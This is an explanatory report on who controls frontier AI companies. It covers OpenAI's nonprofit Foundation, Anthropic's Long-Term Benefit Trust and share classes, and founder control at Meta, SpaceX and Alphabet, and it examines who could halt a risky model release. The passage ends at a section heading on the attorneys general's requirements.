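# Who controls frontier AI companies: accountability for their power and the business risks of their governance

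## How control of an AI company works

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Only a handful of companies do this. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, which belongs to Alphabet; Meta; Microsoft; and xAI, which makes Grok and has been part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX since February 2026. Whoever controls such a company makes the final decision on whether to release a finished model to the public, who serves as chief executive and what purpose the company pursues.

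In an ordinary company, these powers sit at different levels. The chief executive or a lower-level manager decides when a product is ready. The board of directors, a small group that oversees management, hires and dismisses the chief executive. The charter, the company's founding legal document, states its purpose, and amending it normally requires both a board proposal and a shareholder vote. Because shareholders also elect the board, they ultimately control all of these powers, at least on paper.

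It is not always clear who can stop an AI company from releasing a risky model. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) examined this question for OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's internal rules leave the decision to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates, after a group of staff has assessed the risks. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which belongs to the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, can then halt the release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The answer is less clear for Anthropic. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, had seen no explicit rule in the prospectus for the company's November 2026 stock market listing that gives the board the final say over a risky release. Outsiders can therefore learn the voting power of Anthropic's founders to a tenth of a percent without knowing who would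 hold back a dangerous model.

### Shares, votes and the board

A share carries an economic claim on dividends and the company's value, and a right to vote, most importantly on who sits on the board. A company can separate these two rights. In the simplest arrangement, which Microsoft uses, every share has one vote, so a holder of 5% of the company has 5% of the votes.

Supervoting shares carry more votes than their economic stake, and founders usually hold them. A common ratio is ten to one. If founders own a fraction *e* of all the shares, each with ten votes, and everyone else has one vote per share, then the founders' portion of the votes is 10*e* / (10*e* + 1 − *e*). That passes one half as soon as *e* passes 1/11, or about 9%. Mark Zuckerberg's position at Meta is close to the textbook case. Zuckerberg owns nearly all of the ten-vote shares and has 61% of the votes on roughly 13% of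 the economic interest, according to PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, an investor network's page on a shareholder proposal. (The formula gives 60% at 13%.)

Anthropic's seven founders control a majority of votes on general matters through a company they own. The company holds a single special share, Class F, which has no economic rights but always carries 50.1% of those votes, however many new shares Anthropic issues. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that a co-founder could give away 98% of their stock and still have a say in how the company votes its Class F share. Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which have the same economic rights as the shares the public can buy but almost no votes.

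Companies outside AI also have shares with unequal votes. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. OpenAI and Anthropic share a rarer feature, an outside body with power over the board.

When one holder or group has most of the votes for directors, stock exchanges class the business as a controlled company and let it skip some governance rules. Before SpaceX went public, Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, who oversee large public pension funds in New York and California, warned in *Letter to SpaceX re: IPO* that the company could operate without a majority-independent board or independent committees for pay and director nominations. SpaceX did take controlled company status, and wrote in its *Form S-1* (2026),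 the registration document a company files before selling shares to the US public, that it intended to rely on the exemptions. Anthropic also declared itself a controlled company in its *Form S-1* (2026).

A controlled company can still follow the governance rules it is exempt from. Eleven of the twelve board nominees in Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the yearly document that tells shareholders what they will vote on, count as independent. But independence here concerns directors' ties to the company. It doesn't protect them from Zuckerberg, who has enough votes to fill all twelve seats.

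### Whom the directors serve

Directors owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty of loyalty and care. In an ordinary company, they owe it to the company and its shareholders, and boards tend to interpret it as a duty to protect the share price. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, applies to AI developers an argument by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales about the effects of this duty. If a company keeps a costly commitment, such as clean production, a bidder who plans to drop it and earn more can offer shareholders a high price for their shares. A small shareholder who cares about clean production may still sell, since one holding is unlikely to decide the outcome. Directors who want to keep control anticipate such a bid and drop the commitment first. Even without a bidder, they may believe the law requires them to drop it.

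Hart and Zingales call this amoral drift. Their possible remedies include protective clauses in the charter, shares with unequal voting rights, and entrenched boards like those of charitable foundations. Each takes power from ordinary shareholders, and at least one AI developer now uses some version of each.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of those the company affects and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic is a PBC, and so is OpenAI's business, OpenAI Group. The law does not rank the three interests, and only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue over how directors balance them. In practice, the form seems mainly to protect directors. If they give up revenue for safety and an investor sues, they have a defense, as *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网,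 notes in summarizing a TechCrunch report. But the form does not require them to give up revenue. Much therefore depends on who sits on the board, and both companies have taken at least part of the choice of directors away from investors.

A nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI. A nonprofit has no shareholders and exists to serve its stated mission. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time. This power comes from special voting rights and doesn't depend on how many shares the Foundation owns. When OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, the Foundation had 26% of the shares, Microsoft had roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors had the remaining 47%.

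Anthropic uses a purpose trust. Trustees usually manage property for particular people, but those of a purpose trust manage it to achieve a stated aim, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) has up to five trustees and elects a majority of the company's directors. It is a mission guardian, meaning a person or body without a financial stake that can override investors to protect a company's stated mission. The OpenAI Foundation has a similar role but fits the term less well, because its own stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, saw a danger in the number of Foundation directors who also sit on the business's board, telling Stokel-Walker, "It's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

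Employees and suppliers can also have great power without a legal right to it. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Four days later, after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, he was back, and most of the directors behind the dismissal were leaving. *Amoral Drift* concludes that companies such as OpenAI had guarded against the wrong group by weakening their shareholders while leaving themselves open to "superstakeholders". The chapter uses this word for people and firms who aren't conventional shareholders but have a large stake in future profits. AI developers are unusually exposed to superstakeholders because they depend on scarce researchers and on the computing resources of a few very large technology companies.

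Anthropic has since written a little of this informal power into its rules. If the Trust picks or removes one particular director of its four, a board committee can withhold approval and send the decision to an employee vote.

### Accountability, and to whom

Accountability is a decision-maker's duty to explain a decision to someone who can impose a consequence for it. A chief executive who publishes a frank account of a bad decision is being open, but is not accountable to readers who can do nothing about it. A board's power to dismiss that chief executive is of little use if nobody tells the board what happened.

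A stock market listing makes a company explain more about itself, because listed companies have to publish their accounts, their main risks and their voting arrangements. Aprill complained that it is hard to judge how well OpenAI is governed because the law requires so little disclosure. But supervoting shares take away much of other shareholders' power to impose consequences on the people who control a listed company.

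At Meta's 2026 annual meeting, for example, shareholders put forward one proposal about the dual-class share structure and a more modest one asking Meta to report how each class of shares had voted. ICCR (2026), a coalition of religious and other investors, argued for the second on the ground that it would not change voting rights. Meta's board opposed both, saying that the share structure lets management focus on the long term and that existing disclosures were enough. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes and could decide either proposal alone, so outside shareholders in effect needed his agreement even to get a report showing how much they disagreed.

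Microsoft has no controlling shareholder. In 2025, more than 26% of the votes supported a proposal for a report on whether the company's checks catch customers who use its AI and cloud services to abuse human rights. The proposal returns to the ballot on December 8, 2026, with backers who hold almost four times as much stock as last year's, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). Such proposals seldom bind a board even when they pass, but directors who need a majority to keep their seats have some reason to notice when a quarter of the votes go against them.

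Shareholders have the clearest legal claim to hold an AI company accountable, since they put up the money and can lose it. They also gain when the company takes a risk and the harm falls on other people.

Accountability to a mission has to mean accountability to the people who guard it, because only people can question or dismiss a company's leaders. Anthropic described a similar aim in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, where it wrote that it wanted to give directors "the requisite accountability and incentives" to balance profit against public benefit when decisions would reach far beyond the company. But the guardians also need oversight, and the Trust's members choose their own replacements.

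The state can demand answers and enforce its demands with penalties, but only where a statute or an agreement gives it the authority. The attorneys general of California and Delaware used such authority to obtain conditions on OpenAI's restructuring. The people affected by AI systems have the broadest interests but the weakest means of defending them. The directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh those interests, but the people affected have no vote and cannot sue if the directors do so badly.

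### Commercial stability

Commercial stability is the degree to which investors, partners and customers can rely on a company's leadership, supply, terms and funding to continue. It can conflict with accountability. For example, the SSC's power to halt a release safeguards the public but creates a supply risk for a business that has built its product around the next model.

The term covers five risks here, including a blocked product and the sudden loss of leadership. OpenAI's partners faced the loss of leadership in November 2023. Founder control changes this risk but doesn't remove it. Nobody can push Musk out of SpaceX, but he could fall ill or decide to leave. AFP's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026) reported that he is chief executive, chief technology officer and chairman, so his absence would leave a large gap.

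Ownership can also be contested, and its terms can change. OpenAI spent nearly a year in talks with two attorneys general before it could complete the restructuring that settled who owned what. The restructuring also replaced earlier investors' capped returns with conventional stock, which favored those investors, though future changes might not.

The last risk is lost funding, which matters even at a company that is doing well because the sums are so large. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and its money in hand at $131 billion. Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic was profitable at the time, but a company with commitments that large needs its customers and lenders to keep trusting it for years.

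### Who elects the board and who can dismiss the chief executive

The table shows the legal position at six companies in early December 2026. As the events of 2023 suggest, the practical position may differ.

| Company | Who elects the directors | Who can remove the chief executive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation appoints all directors of OpenAI Group | The board of OpenAI Group, whose members the Foundation can replace |
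| Anthropic | The Trust elects four of seven; the founders' 50.1% vote decides the other three | The board |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Class B shareholders elect a majority, and all shareholders together elect the rest; Elon Musk controls both votes | Only the Class B shareholders, so in effect only Musk |
| Meta | All shareholders, yearly; Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes | The board, which Zuckerberg's votes elect |
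| Alphabet (owner of Google DeepMind) | Class A and Class B shareholders, yearly; founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin have just over half of the votes | The board, which the founders' votes can decide |
| Microsoft | All shareholders, yearly, with one vote per share | The board |

Chinese developers range from listed groups such as Alibaba to private firms such as DeepSeek, but all must register a generative AI service with the state before offering it to the public.

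The table simplifies some of these arrangements. The OpenAI Foundation has the sole right to appoint OpenAI Group's directors but a "non-exclusive right to fire" them, according to Not For Private Gain's *November update*, an assessment by critics of the original restructuring plan. The two boards also overlap heavily. The heads of the bank Nubank and the financial company BNY joined both in July 2026. The exceptions are the SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who sit on the Foundation's board and only observe OpenAI Group's. The Foundation still legally controls the business, as it said when it announced Christiano's appointment in September, but if its directors wanted to replace the business's board, they would mostly be removing themselves.

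Anthropic's board can dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, but he sits on the board and his sister Daniela, the company's president, chairs it. One of the seven seats was empty in late October. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company as long as enough of them stay, partly because they and the employees together can overrule the Trust.

Published figures for Musk's voting power differ. Fortune (2026) reported 79% of the votes with 42% of the equity in its account of the letter that pension officials wrote from press reports before the public filing. Axios' *Musk declares himself CEO for life* (2026) reported 85% after the filing, and AFP reported more than 82% at the June listing. The difference hardly matters for the table, because Musk can lose the job only by a vote of the Class B shares, and he holds most of them. Levine and colleagues therefore called him "essentially"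 unfireable.

Alphabet and Microsoft, in the last two rows, are closer to ordinary companies. Ten Alphabet directors, including Page and Brin, stood for election in June (Alphabet, 2026). Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines* required each to win a majority of the voting power present. Microsoft's shareholders vote on December 8. *Microsoft taps Stripe co-founder John Collison for its board* (Bishop, 2026) reported one new nominee and two departures. Another withdrawal in November left eleven candidates, ten of them independent (凤凰网, *微软董事候选人Walmsley退出连任竞选，董事会将缩减至11人*, 2026). Microsoft is the only one of the six companies in which no founder, trust or nonprofit can outvote everyone else. It is also OpenAI's largest outside shareholder, but it appoints none of OpenAI's directors.

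People tend to give one of four answers about who should have the last word over an AI company. Some favor mission guardians, because people with nothing to gain from a risky release are freer to refuse it. Others favor investors, because they bear the losses and can replace a board that fails. A third group favors founders, trusting them to stick to the company's purpose better than changing shareholders would. The fourth group thinks no arrangement inside a company is enough, and that regulators, courts and other outside authorities should decide.

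## The case for mission guardians, and how Anthropic's trust works

The case for mission guardians begins with people who own no shares in an AI company but could be harmed by what it does. Economists use the term "externality" for harm that a deal imposes on someone who never agreed to it. Anthropic based its 2023 argument for the Trust on externalities, giving pollution from factories, financial risk from banks and security risks from weapons makers as examples. Customers, workers and suppliers can often bargain for terms that reflect the harm a company does them, but the general public has no contract with the company to bargain over. Anthropic thought AI might create larger externalities than any earlier technology, from economic disruption to threats to humanity, along with enormous benefits to health and safety.

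Governments usually deal with externalities through law, but Anthropic's next premise was that AI was advancing too fast for the laws and social norms that restrain other dangerous industries to keep up. John Morley of Yale Law School and David Berger and Amy Simmerman of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, who helped design the Trust as Anthropic's outside counsel, attributed this belief to the founders in their essay for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. If the law gets better at restraining AI companies, there will be less reason to give the job to private trustees.

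Anthropic argued that every means of holding directors to account pushes them to put stockholders' financial interests first. Stockholders elect directors and can remove or sue them, and companies often pay directors in stock. Anthropic left aside the debate over whether the law allows directors to consider anyone else's interests.

Suppose, using invented figures, that releasing a model would earn a company $10 billion but carry a 1% chance of an accident that costs its owners $200 billion and everyone else $2 trillion. The owners would gain from the release on average, because their expected loss is only $2 billion. The expected loss to everyone, including the owners, is $22 billion, more than twice the profit. More generally, if *G* is the profit, *p* the chance of an accident, *L* the owners' loss and *H* the loss to other people, the owners gain from a release whenever *G* > *pL*. Leaving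 aside benefits to users, the release is worthwhile overall only if *G* > *p*(*L* + *H*). The owners' interests conflict with the public's when *G* falls between those two amounts, a range that widens as *H* grows. Shareholders also can't lose more than the value of their shares, which limits *L*.

Some shareholders would give up profit to avoid harming others. But Hart and Zingales's argument about amoral drift suggests that a company can't rely on this, because those shareholders may still sell to a bidder who cares less about harm.

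In Anthropic's view, becoming a public benefit corporation solves only part of the problem. It allows directors to weigh *H*, but the people harmed cannot remove a director who ignores it. Anthropic therefore wanted people with no financial interest in the company to choose a majority of the board, and it called the result "a different kind of stockholder". Directors have a reason to consider the public as well as investors if they know these people can replace them.

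Anthropic meant the Trust for extreme events and did not expect the trustees to second-guess ordinary business decisions. It argued that profit and public benefit usually go together, partly because its safety research depends on building frontier models, which commercial success helps pay for. In an extreme case, the Trust could make sure that the company's leaders had reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks, or to protect those models from theft by states, even if a rival got to market first.

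These premises support taking some power away from investors, but they don't show who should receive it. The public doesn't choose the trustees, even though its interests justify the Trust. And people with no stake in the profit may make the opposite mistake from investors. They would share the blame for a disaster but gain nothing from a successful release, so they might give *G* too little weight. The Trust's purpose partly addresses this by requiring trustees to balance stockholders' interests against the public's, rather than simply minimize risk, but it can't guarantee good judgment. Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and wrote that it wasn't ready to recommend it to others.

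### How the listed company divides its votes

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 for a listing on November 19 (Anthropic, 2026). The listing changed who elects some of the directors and left the company with five classes of common stock, only one of which the public can buy. The table follows Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share in profits |
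| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | General matters, including three directors; together, 49.9% of the votes | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, including three directors; 50.1% of the votes | No |
| T | The Trust | Election and removal of the other four directors | No |
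| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | No |

Before the listing, common shareholders elected two directors, the Trust elected four, and holders of preferred stock, the kind venture investors usually receive, elected one, according to a reading of the company's charter in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong. Anthropic had created a seat for its later investors in 2023 so that the board would hear their views. The new structure has no seat reserved for investors. Holders of Class A and Class F stock together elect three directors, and the founders have enough votes to choose all three. The founders therefore gained formal control of a seat that investors used to fill, while the Trust still elects four directors.

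The change makes it unclear whether Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture firm Spark Capital who held the investors' seat, will stay on the board. According to a Reuters report on the draft filing, carried by Ya Libnan as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), the three general seats would go to Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and a director the company had yet to name. Under that plan, Razavi could stay only in one of the Trust's seats. The published outline has no rule against the Trust choosing a venture investor, but doing so would blur the distinction between its directors and those of the shareholders.

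The founders decide by majority vote how to use the Class F share. With seven members, four founders can direct 50.1% of the general vote. A founder can lose membership by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being dismissed for cause.

If the founders can't form a majority, the Class F votes are split in the same proportion as those of the ordinary (Class A) shareholders, 凤凰网 reported. In effect, the Class A shareholders then decide the result. If they split 60 to 40 in favor of a candidate, the Class F share would add about 30 percentage points for the candidate and 20 against, leaving the overall result at 60 to 40. This should be rare while there are seven founders, because an odd number of people can't tie on a yes-or-no question unless someone abstains, but it becomes more likely if one leaves.

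Class F begins to expire when two or fewer co-founders, or their successors, remain in the founders' company, and a transition period follows. Because successors count, the special votes could outlast the seven original co-founders. Once the Class F stock is gone, the board will divide into three groups of similar size whose members serve three-year terms, according to the Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. With this staggered board, only about a third of the seats come up for election each year. Companies once widely used staggered boards to slow hostile takeovers, because a buyer needed at least two yearly elections to win a majority. Most large American companies have since moved to electing every director each year.

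The staggered board would protect Anthropic just as its public shareholders gained real power over the general seats. It would also leave the Trust with the largest block of directors and the founders without a majority. Mowshowitz concludes that the Trust will run Anthropic once enough founders leave.

### Who the trustees are and what they can learn

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains, from the final prospectus, that the trustees have since chosen new members by majority vote after notifying the board's Nominating and Governance Committee, and that trustees serve one-year terms with no limit on renewal. The lawyers' 2023 essay adds that trustees must consult the directors and the chief executive about new members, which gives managers a say, though not a veto, in choosing the people who are there to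 check them.

One of the five positions was vacant at the listing. Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health expert, chaired the Trust in late October. The other trustees were Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist at Harvard.

The trustees' power is of little use if they don't know what the company is doing. The lawyers described a broad right to request information and resources that the trustees reasonably need. The company can refuse in some cases, for example to protect confidential customer information or to avoid work whose cost would clearly exceed its value to the Trust. Trustees also receive advance notice of certain major actions. According to loops's reading of the charter, these include transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares.

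Advance notice doesn't give the trustees a veto. The summary of Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German-language version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the Trust can stop company decisions. That seems true only indirectly, because the trustees can elect directors who will stop a decision or remove directors who won't, but the published terms don't let them overrule a decision themselves.

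Employees can also check the Trust's power over one of its four board seats, which belongs to a "designated" director. If the Nominating and Governance Committee withholds approval of the selection, it can go to an employee vote. The same applies to removing the director, unless the trustees allege misconduct. This check is presumably new, because Class E stock, which carries a vote on a few matters, did not exist before the listing.

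Daniela Amodei, the company's president, sits on the committee that checks the Trust. Anthropic can put her there because a controlled company doesn't need an independent nominating committee. KSL reported that Anthropic is a controlled company because of the Trust's power over the board, so the Trust's own majority makes her seat on the committee possible.

If the trustees neglect their duties, the 2023 terms allow the company to enforce the Trust's obligations in court, along with groups of stockholders who have owned a large enough part of the company for long enough. The general public can't. This is a serious weakness if the purpose of the Trust is to protect people outside the company. Investors would have the motive and the legal means to challenge trustees who became too cautious, but people put at risk by lax trustees would have to rely on the company or long-term investors to sue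 on their behalf.

### A disputed release, seat by seat

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that would be very profitable. Management wants to release it, but the trustees think it is unsafe. All seven board seats are full, and the three directors in the general seats side with management.

The trustees first need to find out about the release. They can request the safety test results, and the company would need a recognized reason to refuse. But the company may not have to warn them before the release. The known rules require advance notice when the company transfers a capable model to someone else, and selling access to one through an app may not count as a transfer.

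If the trustees object, they can take their concerns to the four directors they elected. Those directors don't have to follow the trustees' instructions, because they owe their duties to the company and must balance its three interests themselves. They could honestly conclude that the trustees are wrong. If the other three directors support the release, it goes ahead unless all four of the trustees' directors vote against it.

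An empty Trust seat would make it three against three, and one of the Trust's seats was empty for months in 2026. The charter that loops read let the chief executive break ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If that rule survived the listing, Dario Amodei could cast the deciding vote on a release that his own managers had proposed.

Now suppose all the seats are full, but one of the Trust's directors votes for the release. The trustees can try to replace that director, and their chance of success depends on which seat the director holds.

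| Seats | Who chooses the director | Who can replace the director over this vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three ordinary Trust seats | The Trust | The Trust alone |
| One designated Trust seat | The Trust, with the committee's approval or after an employee vote | The Trust, with the committee's approval or after an employee vote |
| Three general seats | The founders, if a majority of them agree; otherwise Class A shareholders | The founders, on the same condition |

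The Trust can therefore count on being able to fill three seats, the same number as the founders. Whoever holds the designated seat can decide the outcome. If that person supports the release, the committee can refuse to approve a removal, and the trustees then need the employees to agree. Their vote is hard to predict. Employees who own stock would gain from a profitable release, but some may have joined because of the company's stated commitment to safety.

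The same rule could also help the trustees. Class F stock has no vote on the Trust's directors, so the founders can't use it to remove a designated director who opposes the release. The rule makes a sitting director hard to replace, which helps whichever side that director supports. A trustee who foresaw a conflict would want to choose the director carefully, long before any dispute over a release.

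The designated seat may partly explain Mowshowitz's view that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. With the employees' support, the founders could keep a sympathetic director in that seat and have four of the seven votes. If Mowshowitz meant a broader power, the Trust is weaker than this example suggests.

Replacing a director takes time, and management might release the model before the new director arrived, so the board would have to delay the release first. Boards can normally give a chief executive instructions and dismiss one who disobeys, so four determined directors could stop a release even if no rule mentioned releases. But Frazier, the law scholar, had seen no explicit rule in the prospectus that gives Anthropic's board the final say. Sharma (2026) took a more favorable view in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, writing that the filing shows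 who can pause a release. Both could be right if the power to pause belongs to someone below the board. Sharma advised investors to test whether that power would survive a missed revenue target.

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. In October its members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both held Trust seats, according to loops. They are obvious people for the trustees to take concerns to, but no published description of the committee includes a power to halt a release like the one OpenAI's SSC has.

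The founders have power beyond their votes, because several of them run the company day to day and control much of the information that reaches the board. If four directors dismissed Dario Amodei as chief executive, the other founders could help keep him on the board, since they choose who fills the general seats. He might also keep his say over the Class F share. The reported grounds for losing that say include quitting and dismissal for cause, but a dismissal over a disagreement about safety may not count as either.

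Public shareholders could do very little about the release. They can't outvote the founders if the founders vote together, and they have no vote on the Trust's directors. They can sell their shares, or go to court if they own enough stock. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that neither buying shares nor paying for a subscription would give someone much influence over these decisions.

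Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock but have no votes on general matters either. Google and several chip suppliers have contracts that affect when Anthropic can draw on promised financing. Zinner cautions that these rights are not evidence that a supplier has used them to pressure the company. But they would give a supplier another way to pressure Anthropic if a halted release threatened its revenue.

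### Whether investors can still end the Trust

If a halted release cost investors enough money, some might try to get rid of the Trust itself. The "failsafe" provisions Anthropic described in 2023 gave them a way to do so. This termination power let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic explained that the Trust was new and might need correcting, but that it would fail when the stakes were highest if investors could easily undo it. The required supermajority would therefore rise as the Trust gained power.

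The lawyers' essay for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance described three ways to change the Trust. The trustees and stockholders could agree on a change, or a supermajority of stockholders could act alone. The trustees and directors could also agree on a change, but only until the Trust gained the right to elect most of the board. It has had that right since February 2026, so under those terms only the first two routes remain, and both require stockholder approval.

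Before the listing, stockholders acting alone could reportedly override the Trust with an 85% majority. Fried and Reiter defend such a power as a protection for investors. But loops found no provision in the autumn 2026 charter that let other shareholders override the Trust. The charter did allow Class T stock to be converted into ordinary stock, which would end its special rights, but only with the consent of the Trust and large majorities of other share classes.

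These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the power could be, as loops guessed, in the trust agreement, a separate contract that was not public in October. But the lawyers wrote in their essay that the charter, the trust agreement and the main contracts between the Trust and the company all used the same amendment rules, which fits poorly with that guess. Anthropic has amended its charter since then, so it may have moved the power to another document, changed it or dropped it.

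The filings for the listing also suggest that the Trust might not be permanent. Anthropic wrote in them that the Trust "generally" has authority over its directors. According to KSL, the company also planned for Class T stock ceasing to exist or passing to someone who isn't bound by its mission. Directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit. Anthropic said it wanted to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". This shows that the company has considered a future without the Trust, but not that investors can end the Trust.

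It is therefore unclear whether investors can end the Trust now that Anthropic is a listed company. That depends on the terms of the trust agreement since the listing. Some version of the power probably survives, since Anthropic considered it important in 2023 and still stresses flexibility, but the 85% threshold may no longer apply.

Even if the threshold is still 85%, the outcome depends heavily on which shares count. If every share with a claim on profits counted, Amazon and Google would each come close to having a veto. Without Amazon's 14.6%, the other holders would have 85.4%, and without Google's 13.4%, they would have 86.6%. In either case, they would need almost complete agreement to end the Trust. If only Class A shares counted, Amazon and Google would have no vote through their Class N holdings, and the result would depend on public investors, employees and the founders' own ordinary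 shares. If the founders' 50.1% counted too, four founders could block termination by themselves.

Under any of these rules, small public shareholders would be very unlikely to end the Trust on their own. The power to do so would belong mainly to large holders who could act together. That makes it less of a day-to-day threat to the trustees, but if they believed that the founders and the largest investors could abolish the Trust, they might avoid opposing both at once.

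### Stein-Perlman's objection

Before the listing, Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety policies, argued that the Trust might be powerless. He was worried because Anthropic had disclosed that a supermajority of stockholders could overrule the trustees, but not how large the supermajority had to be or how much stock each major investor owned. Outsiders couldn't tell whether overruling the Trust would take nearly every investor or only a few. A company could get credit for having an independent guardian while its investors kept an easy way to remove it.

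This was more a reason to doubt the Trust's power than evidence that it had none, and later disclosures have resolved part of that doubt. The Trust has a legal right to elect four of seven directors. Amazon's and Google's stakes are public, and neither company can vote its shares on general matters. The charter that loops read had no simple override.

Earlier in 2026, when the Trust had only three members, the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston wondered whether an investor supermajority had reduced the number of seats. The final prospectus still provided for five trustees, so the other two seats were vacant.

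The core of the objection still stands. In October, neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement that the Trust appears to have signed was public. As loops pointed out, the voting agreement could commit the trustees to appointing directors in a particular way. If it does, the Trust's right to elect four directors gives it less power than it seems to. Anthropic could largely settle the matter by publishing both agreements in full, as loops called on it to do.

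In a comment that Kingston quoted, Stein-Perlman also said it was "maybe quite concerning" if two AI safety experts had left the Trust and no others had replaced them. The original five trustees included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organization, and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Kingston, writing some time after late May 2026, thought the three trustees then in office covered foreign policy and economic disruption well but were weaker on the danger of people losing control of AI systems. Bernanke was a partial exception, because he had endorsed a book that warns of this danger. Stubbs has since added scientific expertise, but in physics. In October, Mowshowitz still judged that the Trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

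By contrast, Anthropic listed AI safety first among the areas of expertise it intended trustees to have. The difference would matter most in a dispute like the one over the profitable model. Trustees can understand a conflict of interest without technical training, but they may struggle to judge whether a safety test was adequate. They can ask Anthropic for help, but much of the evidence would then come from the managers whose decision they were questioning.

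## How a nonprofit controls OpenAI

Unlike Anthropic, which started as a company and later added a trust to oversee it, OpenAI started as a charity and added a company later. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit based in California, with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI means, roughly, AI that can do most work at least as well as people can. The nonprofit has always controlled the company, but in a weaker sense since October 2025.

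### From charity to public benefit corporation

A nonprofit can accept donations but can't sell shares in itself. In 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns. Any profit above 100 times an investor's original stake would go to the nonprofit, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. If a $10 million investment would otherwise have returned $3 billion, the investor would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion.

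The nonprofit also managed the subsidiary directly. Its board could decide any business question itself, and the mission took priority over profit in every decision. Altman told a US Senate committee in 2023 that the nonprofit would govern any AGI technology OpenAI built.

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end this arrangement. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would become a separate charity for causes such as health care and education, with no more influence over the company than any minority shareholder. The attorneys general of Delaware and California resisted, and in May 2025 OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. It completed the revised plan, which it calls a recapitalization, on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC.

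The recapitalization gave the Foundation a 26% stake, worth about $130 billion. News reports had put its earlier direct stake at about 2%. The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to buy more shares at a set price, which pays off if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. The stake implied a total value of $500 billion, so the company would have to be worth about $5 trillion, before allowing for new shares. OpenAI hasn't published how many shares the warrant covers.

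In exchange, the Foundation gave up the profit above the caps, its direct management of the business, and its special claim to govern AGI. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the loss of that claim "poignant", because OpenAI had created the subsidiary only to pay for building AGI on the public's behalf.

Whether the price was fair depends mostly on how likely OpenAI is to become enormously profitable. The right to profit above the caps was worth nothing if the company did merely well, but it could have been worth trillions of dollars if AGI transformed the economy. Ordinary shares are valuable in both cases, but in the second they bring in less than that right would have. Mowshowitz argued before the deal closed that a fair exchange would leave the nonprofit with more than half of the company. Delaware hired the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyze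 the terms and didn't object to them. Not For Private Gain could not reach a firm view because OpenAI had not published the economics of the warrant or the details of the old profit caps.

The 26% figure also dates from the day of closing. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion in investment at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. If the Foundation still had 26% before this investment and bought none of the new shares, its stake would fall to about 22.6%, worth roughly $190 billion. That is close to Not For Private Gain's September estimate of nearly $200 billion. A smaller stake doesn't weaken the Foundation's power over the board.

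### What the attorneys general required

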